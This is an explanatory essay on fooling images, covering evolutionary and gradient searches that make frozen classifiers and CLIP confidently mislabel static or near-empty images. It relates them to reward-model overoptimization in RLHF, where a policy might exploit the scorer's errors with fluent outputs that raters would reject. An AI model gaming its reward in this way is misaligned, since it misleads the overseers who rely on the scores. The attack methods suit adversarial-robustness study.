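# Fooling images and what they imply for optimizing against a frozen reward model

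## Classifiers, reward models and search over inputs

A fooling image is produced by searching for a picture that a trained image classifier confidently labels as an object people don't see in it. One looks like television static, but the classifier labels it a lion with near certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images to fool AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet came close to the best systems of its day on ordinary photographs. The search left the network unchanged, started from random pixels and kept changes that raised the network's score for a label.

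Developers use a similar procedure when they train a language model to please human raters. They first train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which outputs the raters will like, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. Whether fooling images, such as static that a classifier labels a lion, are a fair warning about this kind of training depends on how the two procedures work, and the one for images is simpler.

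### From pixels to confidence

To a classifier a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image 256 pixels on a side has three values for each pixel, 196,608 in all. The network passes these through many layers of arithmetic, largely weighted sums, and the weights in the sums are the part that training adjusts. The last layer produces one number for each category. These raw scores, called logits, can take any value, positive or negative, and mean little singly. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of category $c$, its probability is

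$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose a network knew only lions, libraries and motorcycles and gave them logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax would return 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding ten to all three logits would leave the percentages as they were, because only the gaps between logits count. The exponential also makes large probabilities cheap. Among 1,000 categories, a logit that stands 7 above all the others already brings a probability of about one half, and a lead of 16 brings 99.99%.

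Such a probability is usually called confidence, but the word is used in two ways. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) uses it for the largest probability on the list, whichever category has it. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), which revisits the fooling-image problem, uses it for the probability of the category the search is aiming for. The two are the same number once the search has succeeded.

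The probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier of this kind cannot answer "none of these". The closest it can come is to spread its probability evenly, giving each of 1,000 categories a tenth of a percent. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe a nearly even spread as the preferred output for an input that belongs to no category. The softmax formula doesn't ensure this result, because it only compares logits with one another and doesn't check whether the input resembles a photograph. A confidence of 90% may well mean that the network is right nine times in ten on pictures like those it trained on, but that accuracy may not hold for inputs unlike the training data (off-distribution inputs).

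### Search with the weights frozen

During training the pictures stay as they are and the weights move. Each photograph $x_i$ comes with a correct label $y_i$, a loss function measures how badly the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ fits that label, and the training procedure looks for weights $\theta$ that make the total loss small:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

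Backpropagation makes this feasible by calculating how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss.

The same machinery runs in the other direction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, left the weights at the values that training had found and optimized the picture instead. Writing $s_\theta(x)$ for the score of the chosen category, the core of the problem becomes

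$$\max_{x}\; s_\theta(x) \quad \text{with } \theta \text{ fixed}$$

The score was the logit for "lion" rather than the softmax probability, so that the search would concentrate on the lion. A search can raise the probability by pushing down the logits of the other 999 categories, without making the picture any more lion-like.

A scorer is a trained network whose numerical output another procedure maximizes. It is frozen if its weights do not change during that search. If a frozen scorer gives a worthless input a high score, the error remains, and a search that finds it can keep exploiting it. Ordinary training has a correction that this search lacks, because each photograph has a label from outside the network, so a confident mistake produces a large loss and changes the weights.

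Most work in this field uses two kinds of search. One is evolutionary search, which keeps a collection of candidate images, makes randomly altered copies, and retains a copy when it scores higher than the best image found so far for a category. It needs only the classifier's output scores, so it can run against a network whose weights are secret.

Gradient ascent uses the network's weights. Neural networks are generally differentiable with respect to their inputs, as *Feature Visualization* explains, so backpropagation can find which direction to change each pixel slightly to raise the score. Gradient ascent moves all the pixels a little in those directions, recomputes the directions, and repeats.

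### Fooling images and adversarial perturbations

Fooling images have a better-known relative. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a natural input that changes the model's output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the phenomenon a year before the lion in the static, and posed it as a search for the smallest change that does the job. Given a photograph $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the perturbation $r$ that solves

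$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l,\;\; x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ returns the classifier's label, $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the valid range. The result is a photograph of a lion that the network labels a library, while a person sees the same lion as before.

A fooling image starts from random noise or a blank canvas, and the search may change it without limit. People looking at the result see static or an abstract pattern. The altered photograph has a correct label, lion, which the network misses, but none of the 1,000 categories is correct for the static, so the classifier's error is its near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss such inputs under an older name, "rubbish class" examples, and credit Nguyen and colleagues with reviving the idea under the new one. Gupta and colleagues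 consider the fooling image in some respects the more severe failure, because an adversarial perturbation corrupts a natural picture, whereas a fooling image may never contain anything that belongs to the category.

Adversarial perturbations and fooling images are less sharply separated than their definitions suggest. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses Szegedy's condition: the search starts from a photograph and must move at least a set distance away from it while keeping the original label. In one example, a photograph of a lion becomes coloured noise, and the classifier still labels it a lion. Borji places adversarial perturbations and fooling images at opposite ends of one scale, which relates the size of a change to how well people and models still recognize the picture. Borji's images start as photographs, but judged by what people see at the end, they belong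 with the fooling images. The constraints on how a search changes its starting point seem to matter more than the starting point itself, and the same holds for language models.

### Reward models and policies

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used such judgments in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train a model at OpenAI that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model that had learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and trained it further on summaries that people had written. Then they paid raters to compare pairs of summaries of the same post and choose the better one in each pair.

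From those choices they trained the reward model. It is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. Training pushes the number for the preferred summary above the number for the rejected one. The usual assumption, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a survey for statisticians, is that the probability of a rater preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

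$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

This formula is softmax applied to two summaries instead of 1,000 categories. If one summary's reward is two points higher, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that the rater will choose it. As with logits, only the differences matter and the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also puts no upper limit on the reward, which can in principle keep rising for as long as the training continues, whereas confidence stops at 100%.

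The model that writes the summaries is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. A policy is a probability distribution over outputs given a situation. Here the situation is a post, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers post $x$ with summary $y$. In each round of training, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the higher-scoring summaries more probable. The reward model's weights stay fixed, so training is a search over the reward model's inputs, carried out by changing the policy's weights instead of pixels.

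Left at that, the procedure would reward anything that raised the number. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for departing from it. Stiennon and colleagues trained on the adjusted reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the summaries that the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the amount subtracted from the reward is called the KL penalty. If each token of a forty-token summary is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference policy, the logarithm is 40 × 0.693, or about 28, and the summary needs 28β more reward to offset the penalty. According to the textbook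 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a larger β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a smaller one leaves it freer to change to increase reward.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason applies the worry about off-distribution inputs to reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes a possible collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score high for the same bad reason.

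How much protection the penalty gives can be read off the mathematics, at least for an ideal policy that reaches the best possible value of the penalized reward. That policy is the reference policy tilted towards high scores:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two summaries differ by one point of reward, the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At the lower β, a summary that the reference policy would almost never write can become the usual answer if the reward model scores it slightly higher than the rest. The penalty limits the search only in proportion to β, and it does not distinguish real improvements from errors in the reward model.

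The reward model also does not have to stay frozen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier work that used the same penalty, includes a version in which people keep judging fresh samples from the policy and the developers periodically retrain the reward model on the new judgments. Freezing the reward model saves money because it can then score any number of outputs without new human judgments.

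Search against a frozen classifier can end in static that the classifier labels a lion, and training a policy hard against a frozen reward model might fail in a similar way. Researchers call this failure overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher score from the reward model goes with better outputs. It might be expected because both scorers learned from a limited set of examples and both searches follow only the score. But a policy starts from fluent language rather than noise, and training penalizes it for moving away from that starting point. It also has to respond to thousands of different posts with one set of weights, while the image search could set each pixel of a single picture freely. Any of these differences might keep the policy producing sensible summaries. They might also only change the failure from obvious gibberish to smooth, well-formed summaries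 that the reward model scores highly and the raters would reject.

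## Images evolved to receive confident labels

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a search for high classifier scores would produce pictures people could recognize. An earlier project, the website PicBreeder, gave them some reason for this hope. Its visitors breed pictures by picking the ones they like, which become the parents of the next batch. Some of the results look like real objects, and AlexNet's top label for them often relates to the name the visitor chose. In the new experiments, the classifier's score replaced the visitors' choices.

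### The search loop and the two encodings

The evolutionary search used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that works on all the categories in a single run. In each round it alters a copy of a randomly chosen image from its archive, and the copy replaces the current best image in every category where it scores higher. An image evolved for one kind of lizard can therefore become the starting point for an image of another kind. The search never compares an image with a photograph or with a person's judgment.

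The outcome depends heavily on the encoding, the way the search represents a candidate image. A direct encoding lists the image's pixel values, which start as random numbers. When the algorithm copies an image, each number has a chance of changing that starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations. The results look like static because the numbers change independently, and even a stripe would need hundreds of pixels to change together.

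The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running it once for every pixel draws the whole picture. The search mutates the CPPN's weights and connections and gradually adds nodes, while the classifier stays frozen. The nodes apply simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate gives the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, which produces mirror symmetry. A sine produces repetition, which makes stripes easy to draw. A single mutation can therefore alter the whole image in an orderly way.

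### Results on digits and photographs

Nguyen and colleagues began with LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. It was trained on MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, and misread fewer than 1% of the test digits. With either encoding, LeNet's median confidence in the evolved images reached 99.99% by 200 generations. The directly encoded images looked like static and the CPPN images had strokes and bars, but people could not read either kind as digits.

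The next experiment targeted AlexNet, which was trained on the far larger ImageNet collection of photographs, to test whether a small training set explained the earlier result. This time the CPPN encoding did much better than direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 categories, although 45 categories had an image at 99% or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

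For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 ImageNet photographs it had not trained on, and 86.7% on the ones it classified correctly. Accepting only labels above some confidence threshold would have let through many CPPN images along with the photographs.

The CPPN search did worst on dogs and cats. ImageNet covers many breeds and so has many pictures of these animals, which may have left the network with fewer errors to exploit. The softmax function may also have made the task harder, because a picture that scores well as a Japanese spaniel tends to score well as a Blenheim spaniel too, and the two labels then split the probability. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the classifier's apparent protection comes from more training data and how much comes from competition between similar labels.

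### What the images contain

Many of the CPPN images make some sense once one knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has the animal's orange against the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Among the digits, images labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars. The search found features that distinguish a category from the others, and it was not rewarded for adding the rest of the object. Separate runs often found different features for the same category, so there were many ways to get a high score.

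Many of the images repeat one element. This could be a side effect of the encoding, since CPPNs tend to produce repetition. To check, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and scored the images again. In many cases the confidence fell, usually slightly, so the extra copies had been raising the score. They inferred that the network responds more to parts and textures than to an object's overall structure, because real objects such as remote controls have a limited number of repeated parts. The inference is reasonable, but small drops in hand-edited images are only modest support for it.

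If these features belong to the category, other networks should respond to them too. The experimenters trained a second network with the same architecture and photographs, changing only the random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the images evolved against one network received the same top label from the other, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 labels. But only 6.1% of the images received that shared label with at least 99% confidence from both. When the two networks agreed, the targeted network was nearly always more confident. So the images contained something both networks had learned, and the search had then added details that raised the targeted network's score in particular.

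Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a deeper and more accurate network, to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet on 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. This suggests requiring a high score from several networks at once as a defence. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by evolving images against the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 categories still had an image with an average of 90% or more, which is possible only if each network gives at least 70%. The median was 65.2%. The ensemble made the search harder, but the search could still exploit features the three networks shared, and since two of them were nearly alike, this was not a severe test of the defence.

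### Fooling images from a few pixels

When a fooling image contains stitching or buttons, the classifier could just be giving too much weight to real evidence. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki removed that evidence in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (2020). Their "sparse fooling images" are a single colour except for a few altered pixels, for instance five in a 32 by 32 image.

For simple classifiers they proved that such images exist, and the linear case shows why so few pixels can be enough. Suppose a classifier has two categories, and each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values from 0 to 255. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two categories' weights for pixel $i$. On a black canvas every pixel is zero and contributes nothing. Turning a set $I$ of pixels white gives the first category a confidence of at least $M$ when

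$$255 \sum_{i \in I} \delta_i \;\ge\; \ln\frac{M}{1-M}$$

For a confidence of 90%, the right-hand side is 2.2, so the weight differences at the chosen pixels only need to add up to 0.0086. A classifier that separates its categories at all will usually have a few pixels with differences that large.

The proofs cover linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer and kernel methods. For deeper networks, Kumano and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the images fooled VGG16 and ResNet-50, two larger convolutional networks (networks that scan an image for small local patterns). Of the four architectures they compared, the most vulnerable was a convolutional network with max pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood and discards its exact position. This fits the earlier finding about repeated buttons, since a network that detects features but loses information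 about how they connect has little basis for rejecting a jumble of them.

### The replication on newer classifiers

According to Gupta and colleagues, the sparse method did not succeed against classifiers trained on ImageNet. They introduced a simpler search, SPOOF, which did. It starts from a black canvas, picks one colour channel of one pixel at random and gives it a random value. The search keeps the change if the probability of the target category rises and undoes it otherwise. It repeats this 50,000 times for each category, without using gradients, a population of images or a pattern-producing network.

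They also repeated the two original searches on AlexNet and on two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network than AlexNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to relate every patch to every other. The original CPPN search used 2,000 tries per category and the original direct search used 8,000, so the replication also included longer runs of 50,000 tries for each. The table gives the median confidence that Gupta and colleagues report over the 1,000 target categories.

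| Search | Tries per category | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original length | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct, original length | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The original results on AlexNet held up, but the longer runs change how to interpret them. With about six times as many tries, direct encoding raised the median confidence from 25.9% to 99.9% on a network trained on a large collection of photographs, which it had seemed unable to fool. The earlier failures were mostly due to stopping the search early, not to resistance in the classifier. Any claim that a scorer is hard to fool likewise holds only for the search method and the amount of effort used to test it.

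The transformer was the easiest to fool when the search worked directly on pixels. SPOOF brought ViT-B/16 to a median confidence of 95% after about 13,700 tries and eventually fooled it in every category. It failed in some categories on the two convolutional networks, which is reflected in the mean confidence but not the median. The mean was 75.4% for AlexNet and 79.5% for ResNet-50, compared with 99.4% for ViT-B/16. With CPPN images, AlexNet was the most vulnerable, so the ranking depends partly on the encoding. One network of each type is also too few to show that attention is the cause, since the three also differ in size and depth.

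SPOOF's images are nearly empty. The median share of altered pixels was 1.25% for ResNet-50, 2.35% for AlexNet and 3.62% for ViT-B/16. This is partly due to the procedure, because 50,000 tries can reach at most a third of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image. The high scores don't depend on starting from a black canvas, since a white one worked almost as well. A canvas of random pixels slowed the search most.

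### Vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the current state of the art, but its design dates from 2020. Their results on the three classifiers show that fooling images still work on models that use attention instead of convolution. But all three classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet photographs and divide their probability among the same 1,000 labels. Leading vision models of 2026 train on far larger collections, and many answer in sentences. The results can't show whether those changes make models harder to fool.

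Evidence from models that connect images with text goes part of the way. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of labels. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and the score $s(x,c)$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It can be at most 1, but good matches usually reach only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for one image that would match a whole set of captions $C$ at once:

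$$\max_x \; \min_{c \in C} \; s(x,c)$$

Taking the minimum forces the search to raise the worst match, so an image can't score well by fitting only a few captions. Ten famous paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles, while a single unrecognizable image, found by following gradients, scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten titles. Another image, aimed at 25 ImageNet categories, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those categories. An image found by an evolutionary search that used only CLIP's scores outscored 97.92% of them. The images also scored well on captions not used in the search, particularly related ones.

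Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap between the regions where CLIP places images and captions. Real photographs can't get very close to any caption, which leaves room for unnatural images to get closer. Moving the two regions closer together cut the first figure from 99.92% to 3.2%, but a new search against the shifted model produced an image that beat 63.2% of the photographs. Two similar, newer models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable, although the images in that test started from photographs and still resembled them.

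CLIP returns a similarity score, whereas a conversational model answers questions about an image. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested three conversational models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They optimized images to make a model report an absent object, restricting the search to natural-looking pictures, and then collected real photographs resembling the results. Across 380 kinds of object, they found more than 19,000 clusters of images that caused the error. The search found images that produce confident mistakes, but people can easily see what these images show.

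For models released in 2026, the evidence is even less direct. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses photographs from which an editor has removed an essential part of an object, with no optimization against the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the part in 98.3% of the original pictures but detected its absence in only 44.1% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected it in 75.4%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that large models still sometimes report what a scene ought to contain. However, an error on an edited photograph is weak evidence of how a model would respond to 50,000 rounds of search. Such a search would also need a numerical score to maximize, which a model that replies in sentences may not provide.

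### Whether people can guess the label

Fooling images are by definition unrecognizable to people, but for several years hardly anyone tested that. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the evolved CPPN images and asked them to guess which of two labels the machine had chosen. The other label was drawn at random from the rest of the set. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them still picked the machine's label more often than chance. Participants also saw eight images of static and chose the one that best matched a given label. They matched every image to the machine's label more often than chance.

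Zhou and Firestone compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. They did not claim that people recognized the objects unprompted. People can distinguish looking like a dog from looking as if it is one, but a classifier that must choose from a list cannot express the difference. On this view, fooling images seem strange partly because the classifier is forced to choose.

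In their reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) first examined the statistics. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two of 48 images counted as agreeing at above-chance rates. About 45% of blindfolded participants would meet that standard. The average participant matched the machine on 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labeled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence.

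Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the randomly drawn alternatives with labels chosen for their resemblance to the image. AlexNet labels one image, a glowing orange curve, a volcano. Participants had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can have such a curve. Across ten images of this kind, they agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% for random alternatives and 25% expected from guessing. People could use the orange curve to narrow the options but not to pick one. The similar alternatives made the test hard, but these labels were also among the network's 1,000, and it still gave its answer more than 99% confidence.

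For static made by gradient ascent, people agreed with the network's labels at chance level, and no single image had agreement above chance. The gap between people and networks seems to vary with the method used to make the image. CPPN images often keep a real cue, while static can have none that people can use.

A last experiment used 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten different networks gave the same label with high confidence. When people chose among competing labels, they picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance, though agreement should have risen if the networks had converged on something people also see. Dujmović and colleagues had first discarded images that plainly depicted their category, which lowers the figure. Even so, the networks' shared label gave almost no indication of what people would choose, so adding more networks trained on the same photographs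 is a poor substitute for asking a person.

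## Gradient ascent on the input, with and without constraints

Gradient ascent on an image follows a short rule. From a starting image $x_0$, usually a plain canvas with a little noise, each step adds a small multiple of the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x s_\theta(x_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x s_\theta(x_t)$ contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the logit $s_\theta$ rises as that value increases. The step size $\eta$ sets how much the pixel values change. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient, whereas an evolutionary search has to find the same information by trial and error.

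Nothing in the rule favours images that look like photographs. To get those, researchers subtract a regularizer, a term $R(x)$ that grows as the image departs from some desired property such as smoothness:

$$\max_x\; s_\theta(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ sacrifices more of the score to get the property that $R$ encourages. With the classifier frozen, whether the search produces static or something people recognize depends largely on the choice of $R$ and the encoding.

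### From visualization to fooling images

Simonyan and colleagues credit the method to Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent, who used it in 2009 to find out what the hidden units of deep belief networks respond to. An image made for that purpose is called a feature visualization. Deep belief networks are an early kind of deep network that learns without labels, so nobody knows in advance which unit corresponds to which category. Simonyan and colleagues used a classifier with one output for each of 1,000 categories and could pick the output for the category they wanted to see.

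Their regularizer was the squared length of the image, $\|x\|_2^2$, with pixel values measured from the average training image. Its gradient is $2x$, so the update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x s_\theta(x_t)$$

Every pixel fades slightly towards the average at each step, so only pixels that keep raising the logit stay far from that average. The resulting pictures contained recognizable pieces of their categories, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and often showed several aspects of the object at once.

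Simonyan and colleagues did not report the classifier's confidence in these pictures, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment. They changed the objective from the logit to the softmax probability, and the starting point to the average ImageNet picture with a trace of noise. Without a regularizer, the search quickly reached 99.99% confidence, and most of the images were unrecognizable.

The experimenters then tried several regularizers. Fading each pixel by 1% per step produced images they judged more recognizable, with an average confidence of 98.6%. Another version used weaker fading, blurred the image slightly after every step and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. The strongest version combined more blurring with a smaller step size. The step size doesn't scale the fading or blurring, so reducing it made both much stronger relative to the gradient update. Many categories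 never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer.

The drop from 99.99% to 98.6% is larger than it looks, because softmax compresses differences near the top. The odds for the target category fall from about 10,000 to 1 to about 70 to 1. Making the images recognizable therefore meaningfully lowered the score, and a search that follows only the score will move past recognizable images to higher-scoring ones.

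Optimizing the probability instead of the logit may have made the images worse. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking results from logits. The usual explanation is that the probability can be raised by pushing down the other categories, but the article suggests that it may just be harder to optimize through the softmax function.

### Why the images fill with fine patterns

Unregularized visualizations look like noise mixed with fine repeating patterns. These patterns have a high spatial frequency, meaning brightness changes from one pixel to the next instead of gradually across the picture. Carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove them. A long optimization run brings out some of what the unit detects in real photographs, but the fine patterns still dominate.

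Part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink an image. A convolution slides a small window over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Many layers use a strided convolution, which moves the window two or more pixels at a time. For example, a window three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall in two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall in only one.

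Backpropagation adds up the contributions from every window that contains a pixel, so some pixels regularly receive more terms than their neighbours. Each pixel falls in one, two or four windows, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because only the strongest value in each neighbourhood receives any gradient. Gradient ascent adds this unevenness to the image at every step, and it accumulates.

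*Feature Visualization* presents this as an important part of the cause, but not all of it. Results from vision transformers, which have non-overlapping patches and no max pooling, support that caution. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also got noise-like images when they optimized pixels directly against these networks. The shape of the gradient helps explain which patterns appear in a convolutional network, but not why the network gives them such high scores.

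### Penalties, transformations and Fourier coordinates

The most direct remedy is to penalize fine patterns. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, here squared:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2$$

Over 100 steps along a row, pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1) add 100 to this sum, while a smooth fade from black to white adds only 0.01. But a single sharp edge adds 1, a hundred times as much as the fade, so the penalty also discourages the outlines of real objects. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect and the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, does slightly better.

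Random transformations attack the patterns indirectly. Before each step, the search shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that it maximizes the average score over many versions of the picture:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[s_\theta(\tau(x))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation. Shifting the image by one pixel disrupts a checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the network's windows, but leaves a fox's ear recognizable. Small transformations are enough, such as the shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5% used in *Feature Visualization*.

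A further remedy leaves the objective alone and changes the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, which is its Fourier representation. In natural photographs the slow waves carry most of the power, and power falls roughly with the square of the frequency. The search can store the strength of each wave instead of each pixel's brightness, on a scale that makes all frequencies equally strong in a typical photograph. If $z$ stands for these rescaled strengths and the matrix $A$ turns them into pixels, then $x = Az$, and a gradient step on $z$ moves the image by

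$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, A A^{\top} \nabla_x s_\theta(x_t)$$

The matrix $A$ weakens each wave in proportion to its frequency and appears twice in the step, so a wave with ten times the frequency of another moves a hundredth as far for the same gradient. The rescaling also removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. *Feature Visualization* applies a similar correction to colours, using correlations measured in the training photographs. The images look much better and develop faster.

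This change of coordinates doesn't rule out any image, because every image has a Fourier representation. The highest-scoring images are the same as before, and a long enough search might still reach them. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different local maxima. The images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that the search is slow and hasn't finished. But the method also reduces fine patterns when the other regularizers are off, which suggests that it steers the search. The CPPN encoding and the longer runs with direct encoding raised the same difficulty, since an image may look natural either because the search tends towards such images or because it stopped before it reached the static.

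### Searching inside an image generator

Smoothness only crudely describes what photographs have in common. A learned prior replaces it with a second network trained on real images. This is often the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The GAN's other network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, while the generator learns to make that harder.

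After training, a search can freeze both the generator $G$ and the classifier and optimize only the latent vector:

$$\max_z\; s_\theta(G(z))$$

Backpropagation runs through the classifier into the picture and on through the generator to $z$. *Feature Visualization* credits Nguyen and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2016, two years after the fooling images. Unlike the Fourier coordinates, a generator excludes some images. A generator that turns 80 latent numbers into 32×32 colour pictures can produce only a small fraction of the possible combinations of 3,072 pixel values, so the optimization can't reach static unless the generator can draw it.

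Another approach uses a learned estimate of how probable an image is, $p(x)$, and optimizes it together with the classifier's output. Bayes' rule shows what the combination amounts to for a category $c$:

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(c)$$

The classifier supplies the first term on the right, and the image model supplies the second. The last term doesn't depend on the image. Static that the classifier labels a lion scores high on the first term but very low on the second. With both terms, maximizing the softmax probability becomes sound, because the image model removes the nonsense images that made logits preferable.

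Learned priors give the most photorealistic visualizations, but they make it hard to tell which features come from the classifier and which from the generator. If the search for "volcano" returns a volcano with a crater lake, the classifier may respond to crater lakes, or the generator may have learned that volcanoes tend to have them. The KL penalty on a language model is a comparable constraint, because it favours text that the reference policy was already likely to produce.

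### Optimizing at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker obtained natural-looking pictures without a generator. Their scorer is CLIP, and the search maximizes the similarity between an image and a description. They express the image as a sum of pictures $P_r$ at resolutions from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

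Tanh keeps the result within the valid pixel range. The search optimizes all the component pictures together. At the coarsest level, one number per colour sets the tint of the entire image, and its gradient sums the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. Fine patterns that push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions largely cancel in that sum, while a change that helps across a whole region adds up. The coarse components therefore respond strongly to broad features and barely to fine ones.

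The search also needs random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added pixel noise. Fort and Whitaker build the method up in stages to show what each part contributes. Optimizing the pixels directly gives noise. Adding the transformations and averaging over three CLIP models brings some structure but not a coherent picture. Adding the resolutions gives recognizable scenes, including volcanic eruptions in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night, after only 100 steps. In one such image, power falls with about the square of the frequency, as in natural photographs. The method also works with a single CLIP model, so the averaging matters less than the other parts.

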